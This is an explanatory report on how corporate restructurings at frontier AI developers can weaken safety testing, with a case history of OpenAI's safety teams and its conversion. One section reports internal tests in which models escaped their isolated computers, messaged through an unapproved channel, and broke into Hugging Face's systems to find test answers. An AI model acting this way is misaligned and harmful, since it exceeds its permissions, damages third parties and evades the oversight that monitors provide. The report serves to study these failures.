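# Safety Risks When AI Developers Restructure

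## What counts as a restructuring and how it can weaken safety work

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known in the West. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and decide whether a model is safe enough to release, largely under rules they wrote themselves. They also restructure often. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and now runs a for-profit company, xAI belongs to a rocket maker, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Such changes can affect whom the people testing the models report to, how many of them remain and how much time they have. Regulators of refineries, railways and nuclear plants have long treated reorganisation itself as a hazard.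 The question is newer for AI developers, and there is less evidence about it.

### Five kinds of restructuring

A restructuring is a change in a developer's legal form, ownership or internal organisation. It takes five forms:

- A conversion changes the legal form. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business under its nonprofit into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.
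- A merger joins two companies. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and the social network X came together under one holding company in March 2025.
- An acquisition puts one company under another's ownership. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.
- A share listing opens ownership to the public. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).
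- An internal reorganisation moves teams, posts or reporting lines and leaves ownership alone. Google planned to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and into its global affairs organisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

The forms overlap. A conversion can clear the way for a listing, and an acquisition usually brings internal reorganisation. Much of any harm the first four kinds do to safety work comes through the fifth, internal reorganisation, because a new charter does not by itself take anyone off a safety test.

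### What the safety function does

A developer's safety function is the people, authority and resources, anywhere in the company, that it devotes to finding and limiting the dangers of its models. Developers describe the function's main tasks in their safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold.

Capability tests come first. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026, staff rate a model's abilities on three tiers in each of three areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of human control over the model. The framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, but OpenAI has set no tiers for it and is still working out how to assess it. In chemistry and biology, a model reaches the second tier when it can give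 a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. The automated tests are proxies. Some can help show that a model has not reached a new tier, but a high score does not prove that it has. Experts therefore also probe the model by hand (red-teaming), and the final decision is "a holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

The next task is to build safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, monitoring after launch and protection of the model's files against theft. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI has committed not to deploy the model until it has added more safeguards. The model must then pass a release review, which consists of tests and decisions, before release or wide internal use. Staff write a justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Under the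 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. After release, the safety function also detects incidents, judges their severity, finds their causes and works out whether the law requires a report to the authorities.

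The last step is reporting to the board. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff draft a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must also approve.

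Almost every step in these procedures depends on a particular person or group having the job, the time to do it, and enough influence to be heard. A restructuring can remove these people, leave them less time, or weaken their influence.

### How a restructuring weakens safety work

A restructuring can leave tasks with no one responsible for them. An organisation chart shows a person's main job but not their other duties, such as a place on the weekend emergency rota. The Paks nuclear plant in Hungary contracted out the operation of its fuel-cleaning system in 2000. The reactor operations staff never developed, reviewed or approved the cleaning procedures, and in 2003 thirty fuel assemblies overheated in the cleaning tank. *Organisational Change Management* (Tait and Whitehead, 2017) lists vague responsibility for safety matters among the problems common to Paks and five other accidents that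 followed organisational change. At an AI developer, the neglected task might be rerunning a test after a model update, which one evaluator had always done without being assigned it.

When staff leave, a developer can lose knowledge that was never written down. Because the tier decision rests on judgement, the people who made the last one know undocumented details, such as which test a model had learned to game or why a threshold was set where it was. The loss may go unnoticed for a long time. The Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* (2020), guidance for the energy industry, includes the case of a company that cuts its specialist engineers and sees no trouble until a rare problem arises two years later. Staff who no longer remember why a control exists may also let it lapse without realising that this is unsafe.

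Restructuring itself creates work. People must write handover notes, train replacements, apply for their own jobs and learn new procedures, usually while the old work continues. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, warns in *Organisational change and major accident hazards* (2003) that even a reorganisation meant to shrink the workforce generally adds to the workload while it lasts.

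Reporting lines matter because a safety team's findings are often unwelcome to people with a product to ship. Google's move would bring its responsibility team closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work, and DIGITIMES reported that people inside the company worried the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. In July, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that one executive would take charge of both research and safety at OpenAI after the head of safety left. Such arrangements may help safety staff learn about a new model sooner, since they sit closer to research. But one person then settles disagreements between research and safety, and the board may never hear of them.

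Restructuring competes with safety work for leaders' attention. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, the chief executive has a final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and a share listing makes heavy demands on the same person. The people planning a restructuring also become less objective. The Energy Institute describes how planners who have put months into a scheme come to treat any challenge to it as a threat and dismiss warnings they would have heeded at another time.

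New owners and shareholders can bring new financial pressure. A 1998 British defence review called for a 20% budget cut, and the Royal Air Force spent years reorganising to achieve it. In 2006 a Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Tait and Whitehead recount that the independent review listed, among the contributing factors, a shift from a safety culture to a business culture focused on cutting costs. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, safety work adds cost and delay, so effort shifts towards making the product do more. If the company is listed, its share price can reflect such a delay within hours.

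Lastly, people who are unsure of their jobs may keep quiet about safety concerns. Anthropic's policy lets staff report breaches anonymously, gives them more than one person to report to and promises protection from retaliation. That protection is harder to rely on during a reorganisation, because an employee who objects in March and loses their post in the restructuring in May will struggle to show that the two are connected. Colleagues who see this happen may conclude that objecting is risky.

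### The new structure and the way there

Some of these dangers outlast the transition, which runs from the announcement until the new arrangements are staffed and working. A merged reporting line is part of the new structure and will still be there in five years, whereas the extra work of the move ends with the transition. HSE distinguishes the risks of "where you want to get to" from those of "how you get there" and asks employers to assess both. According to the Energy Institute, planners often study only the first.

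An invented example shows why that is a mistake. A developer has forty evaluators who each have 30 hours a week for testing, or 1,200 hours in total. A release review needs 900 hours of testing and is due in one week. Then a restructuring begins. Ten evaluators leave, and the other thirty lose a fifth of their testing time to the transition, which leaves each of them 24 hours.

| Situation (invented figures) | Evaluators × hours | Hours available | Against the 900 needed |
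|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restructuring | 40 × 30 | 1,200 | 300 spare |
| Departures only | 30 × 30 | 900 | none spare |
| Transition work only | 40 × 24 | 960 | 60 spare |
| Both together | 30 × 24 | 720 | 180 short |

With only 720 hours available, the developer must delay the release or cut the review by 20%. Neither the departures nor the transition work would have caused this shortfall alone, so a manager who checked them separately would have found no problem with either. Once the transition ends, there is enough time for the full review again, but the new structure still leaves no spare hours for an incident or a surprising result.

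The delay in this example is short, since 900 hours of work takes a week and a quarter at 720 hours a week. Developers do sometimes choose delay. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one kind of training while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But that pause followed an incident in which an unreleased model had reached outside systems, and an incident is much harder to ignore than a staffing gap. Cutting tests is easier to do quietly, because the evaluators can leave out the slowest ones. A cut made that way would count as a safety lapse, which is a required or promised safety task that someone skips, shortens, leaves without an owner or overrules without recording a reason.

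### How a restructuring can improve safety

A reorganisation can also improve safety work by giving a company a reason to review its safeguards and settle who is responsible for what. A merger can pool two companies' safety expertise, a transfer can bring specialists into a team that lacked them, and new capital can pay for more evaluators. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), OpenAI advertised in December 2025, after its conversion, for a head of preparedness to lead the technical strategy and execution of its Preparedness Framework. A well-run reorganisation should put one senior person in charge of such work and preserve the authority of the post. A restructuring is therefore a reason to check the safety function, but it does not prove that anything has gone wrong.

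### Rival explanations

When several safety researchers leave in the months after a developer restructures, the restructuring may have driven them out, or something else may have caused both events. Each case needs testing against at least three possible common causes.

Commercial pressure is the most obvious alternative explanation. On 30 September 1999, workers at the JCO uranium plant in Tokaimura, Japan, poured several times the permitted amount of enriched uranium solution straight into a tank, bypassing equipment designed to prevent a nuclear chain reaction. Three of them suffered acute radiation syndrome. Tait and Whitehead report that JCO had restructured a year earlier because electricity deregulation had put it under severe commercial pressure. The restructuring increased the crew's workload and introduced night shifts. The crew then lost its most experienced member to ill health,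 and those who remained were in a hurry to finish. These events fit the mechanisms above, but the same commercial pressure might have led to the shortcut without any restructuring.

Rapid growth could also explain the pattern. A company that doubles its staff in a year has to reorganise its teams, and more people will leave even if the departure rate stays the same. A count of departures is therefore hard to interpret without the total number of staff. The last possible explanation is an earlier dispute about safety between researchers and executives, which may lead the researchers to resign and the executives to reorganise the teams.

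Comparing companies helps show whether a restructuring weakened safety work. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers publicly left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. OpenAI had converted four months earlier, but Anthropic's listing was still nine months away, so the departures may have had a cause common to the whole industry. Timing also helps, because a restructuring cannot have caused departures that began before anyone had planned it. The best evidence would be a specific task that had an owner before the restructuring and none after it.

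The end of a team is weak evidence by itself that safety work has weakened. OpenAI broke up its robotics team in November 2026 and moved the researchers to other teams because its thinking about how to build general-purpose robots had changed, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026). Sometimes it is disputed whether a team has ended at all. For example, OpenAI denies the reported end of its Preparedness team, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

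### Normalisation of deviance

A slower process can make a temporary weakness permanent. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way small departures from a standard become the standard when nothing bad happens. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen for years that the seals in the booster rockets were eroding, but every safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. By the eve of *Challenger*'s last launch, those who wanted to delay it had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. In Vaughan's account, this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and the managers who approved the launch believed it was safe.

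In the invented example, a developer cuts its review from 900 hours to 720 and sees no harm. It has learned very little about whether the other 180 hours mattered, but it may still plan 720 hours for the next review.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI developers. They point to competitive pressure to release, confidence drawn from earlier releases that went well, safety findings that never reach decision-makers, and oversight that depends on the companies it is meant to check. They acknowledge that this application is conceptual rather than empirical. They chose historical cases such as *Challenger* to show how the process works, but these cases cannot show how often it ends in disaster. They also concede that the departures of safety researchers and the repeated rewriting of safety frameworks would fit organisations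 that are learning under difficult conditions. As a partial test, they propose tracking successive versions of each framework. The changes should follow new safety information if developers are learning, and competitive events if deviance is becoming normal.

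## OpenAI's safety teams through successive reorganisations, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's record is unusually full because the company has repeatedly reorganised its safety teams since 2023 and many of the people who left have publicly explained why. Most of the record consists of resignations, which are weak evidence that a test was not done, since someone may resign because they were unhappy or had a better offer. A smaller part concerns work that OpenAI shortened, published late or failed to pass on to the people who needed it.

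### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the commercial business, and its directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, and within five days OpenAI announced Altman's return. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, who had all voted to remove him, left the board. Sutskever, the chief scientist, had changed his mind after the vote.

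Toner later said that safety was part of the reason for Altman's dismissal. According to Fortune (2024), she said in an interview that Altman had misled the board "on multiple occasions" about safety processes and had not told it about the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety. Both accounts may be right, because a board that cannot rely on what it hears about safety testing has a reason to lose trust even if it knows of no dangerous product.

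The crisis changed the top of the safety teams' reporting line but not the teams or their tasks. The directors who had complained about poor information were gone, and staff had watched the board fail to enforce a decision against the chief executive.

### Superalignment and the promised computing power

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, and the company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both men resigned in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same week. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* presents his remark alongside later closures.

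Other research groups took on the team's work. John Schulman, a co-founder, became the scientific lead for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. He left for Anthropic in August, so alignment work had lost its leaders twice in three months.

Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) reported, citing about six anonymous people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to its share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests. OpenAI could answer that the pledge ran for four years and the team lasted only ten months, but once the team was gone, nobody was left to claim the remainder. If the report is right, OpenAI did not keep a promise about safety work, and that is more serious evidence than the two resignations.

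### Exit agreements and the count of departures

In the same month, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company. The terms also barred them from mentioning the agreement. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and that he had not known about the clause. Within about a week, the company released most former employees from the ban on criticism.

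These agreements cut off a source of information, although they took no safety task away from anyone. An evaluator who has just resigned is often the person best able to tell a regulator that a test was rushed. The agreements also mean that silence from people who left before May 2024 is not evidence that they were content.

The best-known figure for the losses comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. He told Fortune for *Exodus at OpenAI* (August 2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on long-term safety remained, a fall of nearly half. He was estimating from outside, months after he resigned, and the total depends on who counts as a long-term safety researcher. Without a departure rate for OpenAI's other researchers, it is also impossible to tell from this figure whether safety staff were leaving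 faster than their colleagues.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for it. OpenAI disbanded the team. The team's economic researchers moved under the new chief economist, others joined teams elsewhere in the company, and Brundage arranged for a newer team, Mission Alignment, to take over some projects.

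That arrangement lasted about 16 months. Altman had announced Mission Alignment on 25 September 2024, the day the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said she was leaving and Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to convert. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". By mid-August Achiam had left too. Any projects AGI Readiness handed to his team had therefore lost their second owner within two years, and it is unclear who, if anyone, has taken them over.

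According to Platformer, OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team to promote its stated mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. The team did not run the capability tests that determine whether a model may launch, so its closure is evidence about the company's priorities but provides little evidence about release reviews. The Next Web calls the team the successor to Superalignment, which overstates the technical loss from its closure.

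*Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reported that Vallone, who led research on model policy, had also left that winter and joined Anthropic. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT.

### Release reviews in 2024 and 2025

Evidence of how OpenAI reviewed models before release bears more directly on safety than a list of the teams it closed. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the Preparedness team's tests of GPT-4o, launched that May, into a single week. The team tested models for catastrophic risks, and GPT-4o was an early trial of its new procedure. People at the company had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch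 had been stressful. This happened before the Superalignment team closed, so the closure cannot have caused the rushed testing.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers who once had months with a new model now sometimes had days. OpenAI attributed part of the change to automated testing. Automation can save much time on standard questions, but it saves less when experts probe a model by hand. Shorter testing time is therefore a warning sign, but whether it amounts to a lapse depends on which tests the staff dropped.

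Late and missing reports are easier to check. OpenAI released its deep research tool in early February 2025 but published the accompanying safety report, known as a system card, more than three weeks later, too late for anyone deciding whether to use the tool in its first weeks. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on all significant new models, so whether it broke that promise depends on whether GPT-4.1 counts as significant.

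OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, dropping persuasion from the abilities it tracked with thresholds. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions such as publicly acknowledging the adjustment. Barkett and colleagues suggest asking whether such revisions follow safety findings or competitive events. The clause about rivals explicitly allows changes in response to competition, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has ever relaxed a safeguard under it.

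### July 2026: a new reporting line during an incident

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, told staff in the week of 10 July 2026 that he was leaving. His work covered alignment and the preparedness tests. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, reported that Heidecke's exit followed a reorganisation meant to integrate safety with research. OpenAI's safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who took the broader title of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

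Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, held the same vice president title for a few months in 2024, although The Next Web describes the role as newly created. According to the article, the change was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader.

Chief research officer Mark Chen explained the change in a memo quoted by WIRED. He wrote that demands on safety were growing because OpenAI was training models faster and "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". Chen thus confirmed that safety staff had less time between models, though he did not concede that reviews had become worse.

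While this was happening, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests in which its models escaped the computers meant to isolate them, exchanged messages through an unapproved channel and reached the internet. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find answers to the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except those for the organisational changes, which come from press reports.

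| Date in 2026 | The models and the response | OpenAI's organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees a model using the unapproved channel and reaching the internet | |
| 5 July | Security staff open an incident, then allow tests to resume after repairs | |
| By 10 July | Models have regained internet access | Safety teams report to Glaese; Heidecke is leaving |
| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face's systems | |
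| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects the activity, links it to Hugging Face and discloses its part | |
| End of July | Investigation continues | Financial Times dates the end of the Preparedness team to this point |

The most important lapse came in late May. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that staff had failed to notice the behaviour for weeks. OpenAI's fuller account, published later that month, is in one way worse, because it says that some staff had noticed but the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the channel or understand what it meant. OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in how it had escalated early warnings and promised clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run.

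Heidecke's exit cannot explain a warning that was missed six weeks earlier. The reorganisation may have begun before his announcement, but nothing public connects it to the missed warning. Its effect on the response to the July attack is harder to judge, because the change of leaders and the attack coincided almost to the day. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization" at the time. That could have slowed the response, but showing that it did would require finding a person who should have acted between 5 and 19 July and whose job was changing.

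OpenAI also did not run its automated monitors on these tests. The monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous intent, and OpenAI already used them on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and it misjudged the danger of these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. Whether the lack of monitoring broke a promise is disputed. Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July that OpenAI's framework required protections against misbehaviour when it used a model like GPT-5.6 heavily inside the company, and that some experts doubted the protections were properly in place.

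Staff did stop a model in another case that OpenAI disclosed that month. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and only then restored limited use.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

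On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, as part of "streamlining" before a share listing. OpenAI denied the report the next day. A spokesperson told Constantin that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw its story.

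Both sides agree that OpenAI has divided the work by subject among senior staff. Engadget also reported in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness, which it understood to be the only change to the team. OpenAI had advertised the job in December 2025, so the post lost its holder within eight months. The article also mentioned staff cuts, but Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job.

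The tasks continued under named subject areas but no longer had a single owner. Jain, who works under Glaese, now connects the areas. A specialist in charge of biology may do that job better than a generalist, but some risks cross the boundaries. A model that can plan a cyberattack and also hide its intentions from a monitor is a problem for two leads. Someone also has to notice when one area's tests are taking staff from another's.

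The spokesperson's list of research leaders did not cover harmful manipulation, the area without tiers. Its omission from a short press statement is weak evidence that nobody is responsible for it, but it is reasonable to ask the company who is responsible under this arrangement.

The Preparedness change was the third reported reorganisation of OpenAI's safety teams in 2026, after those involving Mission Alignment in February and the new reporting line in July. Departures also continued. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. Axios described these exits as part of a wider clear-out of executives before the company's expected listing. One of its sources called the clear-out long overdue and blamed underperformance. Commercial chiefs left in the same weeks, which makes it harder to interpret the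 safety exits as a purge of safety staff.

### The Astra threshold

On the night of 6 August, within about ten days of the reported change to Preparedness, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them given only a general instruction. OpenAI had never placed a model at that level. The conclusion indicates that staff were still running the tests after the change, and that the result reached people who could act on it.

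OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Other work continued, although some coverage gave the impression that OpenAI had halted work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were ready.

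The Hugging Face incident also led to a separate pause. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. The company also said its new monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

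OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described a new test, built from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual protections, tried to do so in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

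This is good evidence that the framework still constrained the company. Staff applied a threshold that predated the reorganisation to a valuable model, and OpenAI accepted delay and expense. But the evidence is limited because OpenAI made both judgements itself, going from "cannot rule out" to "sufficient for release" in 25 days. It also did so weeks after a public embarrassment, when ignoring the threshold would have been unusually damaging, so a quieter year would be a better test of the framework.

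OpenAI also announced in August that it would revise the framework. This revision followed an incident and a test result, so by the standard Barkett and colleagues propose, it looks more like learning than the 2025 clause about rivals did. The wording of the new version will matter more than what prompted it.

### Integration and independence

Chen argued for putting safety inside research so that safety staff would have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A separate team may first see a model when it is nearly finished and the launch date is fixed. By then, the company can only patch or tolerate a problem that would have been easy to correct in training.

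Critics are more concerned about disagreements between the two sides. According to The Next Web, they argue that a safety team under a research leader has less power to delay or block a product. If Glaese rejects an evaluator's objection, the evaluator has to appeal to someone above her, whereas a separate safety chief could have taken the same objection to the chief executive as an equal.

The July incident provides some support for both sides. Researchers tested powerful models without protections that OpenAI already used on its products, and safety staff involved in designing the tests might have noticed that these were missing. The lost warning from May supports the critics, because whoever saw it needed a way to reach someone with the authority to stop the work.

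OpenAI's history suggests that having a separate safety team is not enough to give safety staff control over budgets or schedules. Superalignment had its own leaders and a public pledge of resources, but it reportedly could not get the computing power it had been promised. Preparedness was a separate team when the GPT-4o tests were cut to a week.

Staff can have the power to stop work under either structure. Since the incident, OpenAI has expected staff who receive its most severe alerts, whichever vice president they report to, to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule covers a model that is misbehaving at that moment, but it does not let anyone veto a launch that leaves too little time for testing. The independent check on launches is the board's Safety and Security Committee, whose powers are also addressed in the conditions that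 two attorneys general set on the conversion. The committee oversaw the review of the Hugging Face incident, according to OpenAI (2026). It can only weigh objections that reach it, so a direct route from evaluators to the committee matters more when reporting lines are merged.

### Dismissals and outside assessors, autumn 2026

On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The fullest form of such a document is a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. The same week, the company dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety cases programme.

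The other two were Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in a letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, during its investigation of the July incident. OpenAI told NPR that it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information, and denied punishing them for their views on safety (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

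The public evidence does not show which account is true, but the effect on other employees may not depend on that. The three claimed that conduct that had been normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal, and colleagues who believe them will be more careful about calling an outside evaluator. The safety cases programme also lost a leader, and the link with METR lost a contact. Either loss would be a lapse only if the work then stopped.

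David Robinson's resignation became public at about the same time. He had led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied major launches, and he argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI's culture was broken. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Robinson wanted AI laboratories to run like nuclear plants. He objected mainly to releasing models and improving the guardrails as problems appear, which he said "guarantees periodic failures". *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) noted that the original press report drew no connection between his exit and the dismissals. As with Wang and Korbak, the thing to watch is whether the work continues, which here means launch reports that appear on time and in the same detail as before.

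On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company, under rules for resolving disputes and publishing results. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Even so, because the assessors' careers do not depend on OpenAI's managers, they could restore some of the independence that the July reporting line weakened. To do that, they would need to be able to see the work that worries them and publish what they find.

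OpenAI does not appear to have listed its shares yet. It had filed confidentially for a listing by July, and in mid-August Axios described the listing as expected. At the start of December 2026, OpenAI has recently reorganised its safety teams and has promised to revise its Preparedness Framework.

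## The conditions two attorneys general set on OpenAI's conversion

OpenAI completed its conversion, which it calls a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments from it, several of them about safety, and agreed not to object. OpenAI carried out its 2026 reorganisations under these commitments. They give public officials some legal power over how OpenAI's directors oversee its models, but they deal mainly with boards and shares and do not mention the teams that test the models.

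### Why charity law applied

Both states relied on charity law rather than a law about AI. OpenAI, Inc., the original nonprofit, is a Delaware corporation, and its directors must use its assets for its charitable purpose. A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who neglect that purpose, so the state oversees it. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

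California's authority comes from a charitable trust statute that covers nonprofits doing business or holding assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract that OpenAI and the state entered into on 27 October 2025, cites this statute as its basis.

Charity law let the two attorneys general insist that directors stay loyal to the mission and that the nonprofit get a fair price for what it gave up, but it contains no standard for judging whether a model was adequately reviewed before release. They had this power only because OpenAI began as a charity.

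### From ending nonprofit control to keeping it

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, two weeks after the first reports that OpenAI planned to convert. Under the plan OpenAI published in December, a new public benefit corporation would have run the whole business, while the nonprofit would have hired its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have held shares but lost control of the business, including any power to stop a release.

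Opposition to the conversion grew in April 2025. On 9 April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. That month, former employees and nonprofit lawyers also launched the Not For Private Gain campaign with an open letter to both attorneys general. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office attributes the decision to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The campaigners were asking for much the same thing at the time, so it is hard to say how much each group contributed.

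OpenAI rejected the criticism even as it changed the plan. It told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, sent on 15 May 2025, that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Some critics still opposed the revised plan. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both offices to reject it, arguing that the combined organisation had operated as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

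### The structure completed in October 2025

The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. Class N gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, issue shares that carry a vote on directors. These rights last only while the Foundation holds the Class N stock, and the Foundation's board decides whether to give up that stock.

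Other shareholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation that allows a two-thirds shareholder vote to dismiss a director, though shareholders other than the Foundation may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow the stakes above, those shareholders hold 74%, and about nine-tenths of their shares would have to vote together to reach two-thirds, which is impossible without Microsoft. Removing directors would become easier for them if a share listing diluted the Foundation's stake.

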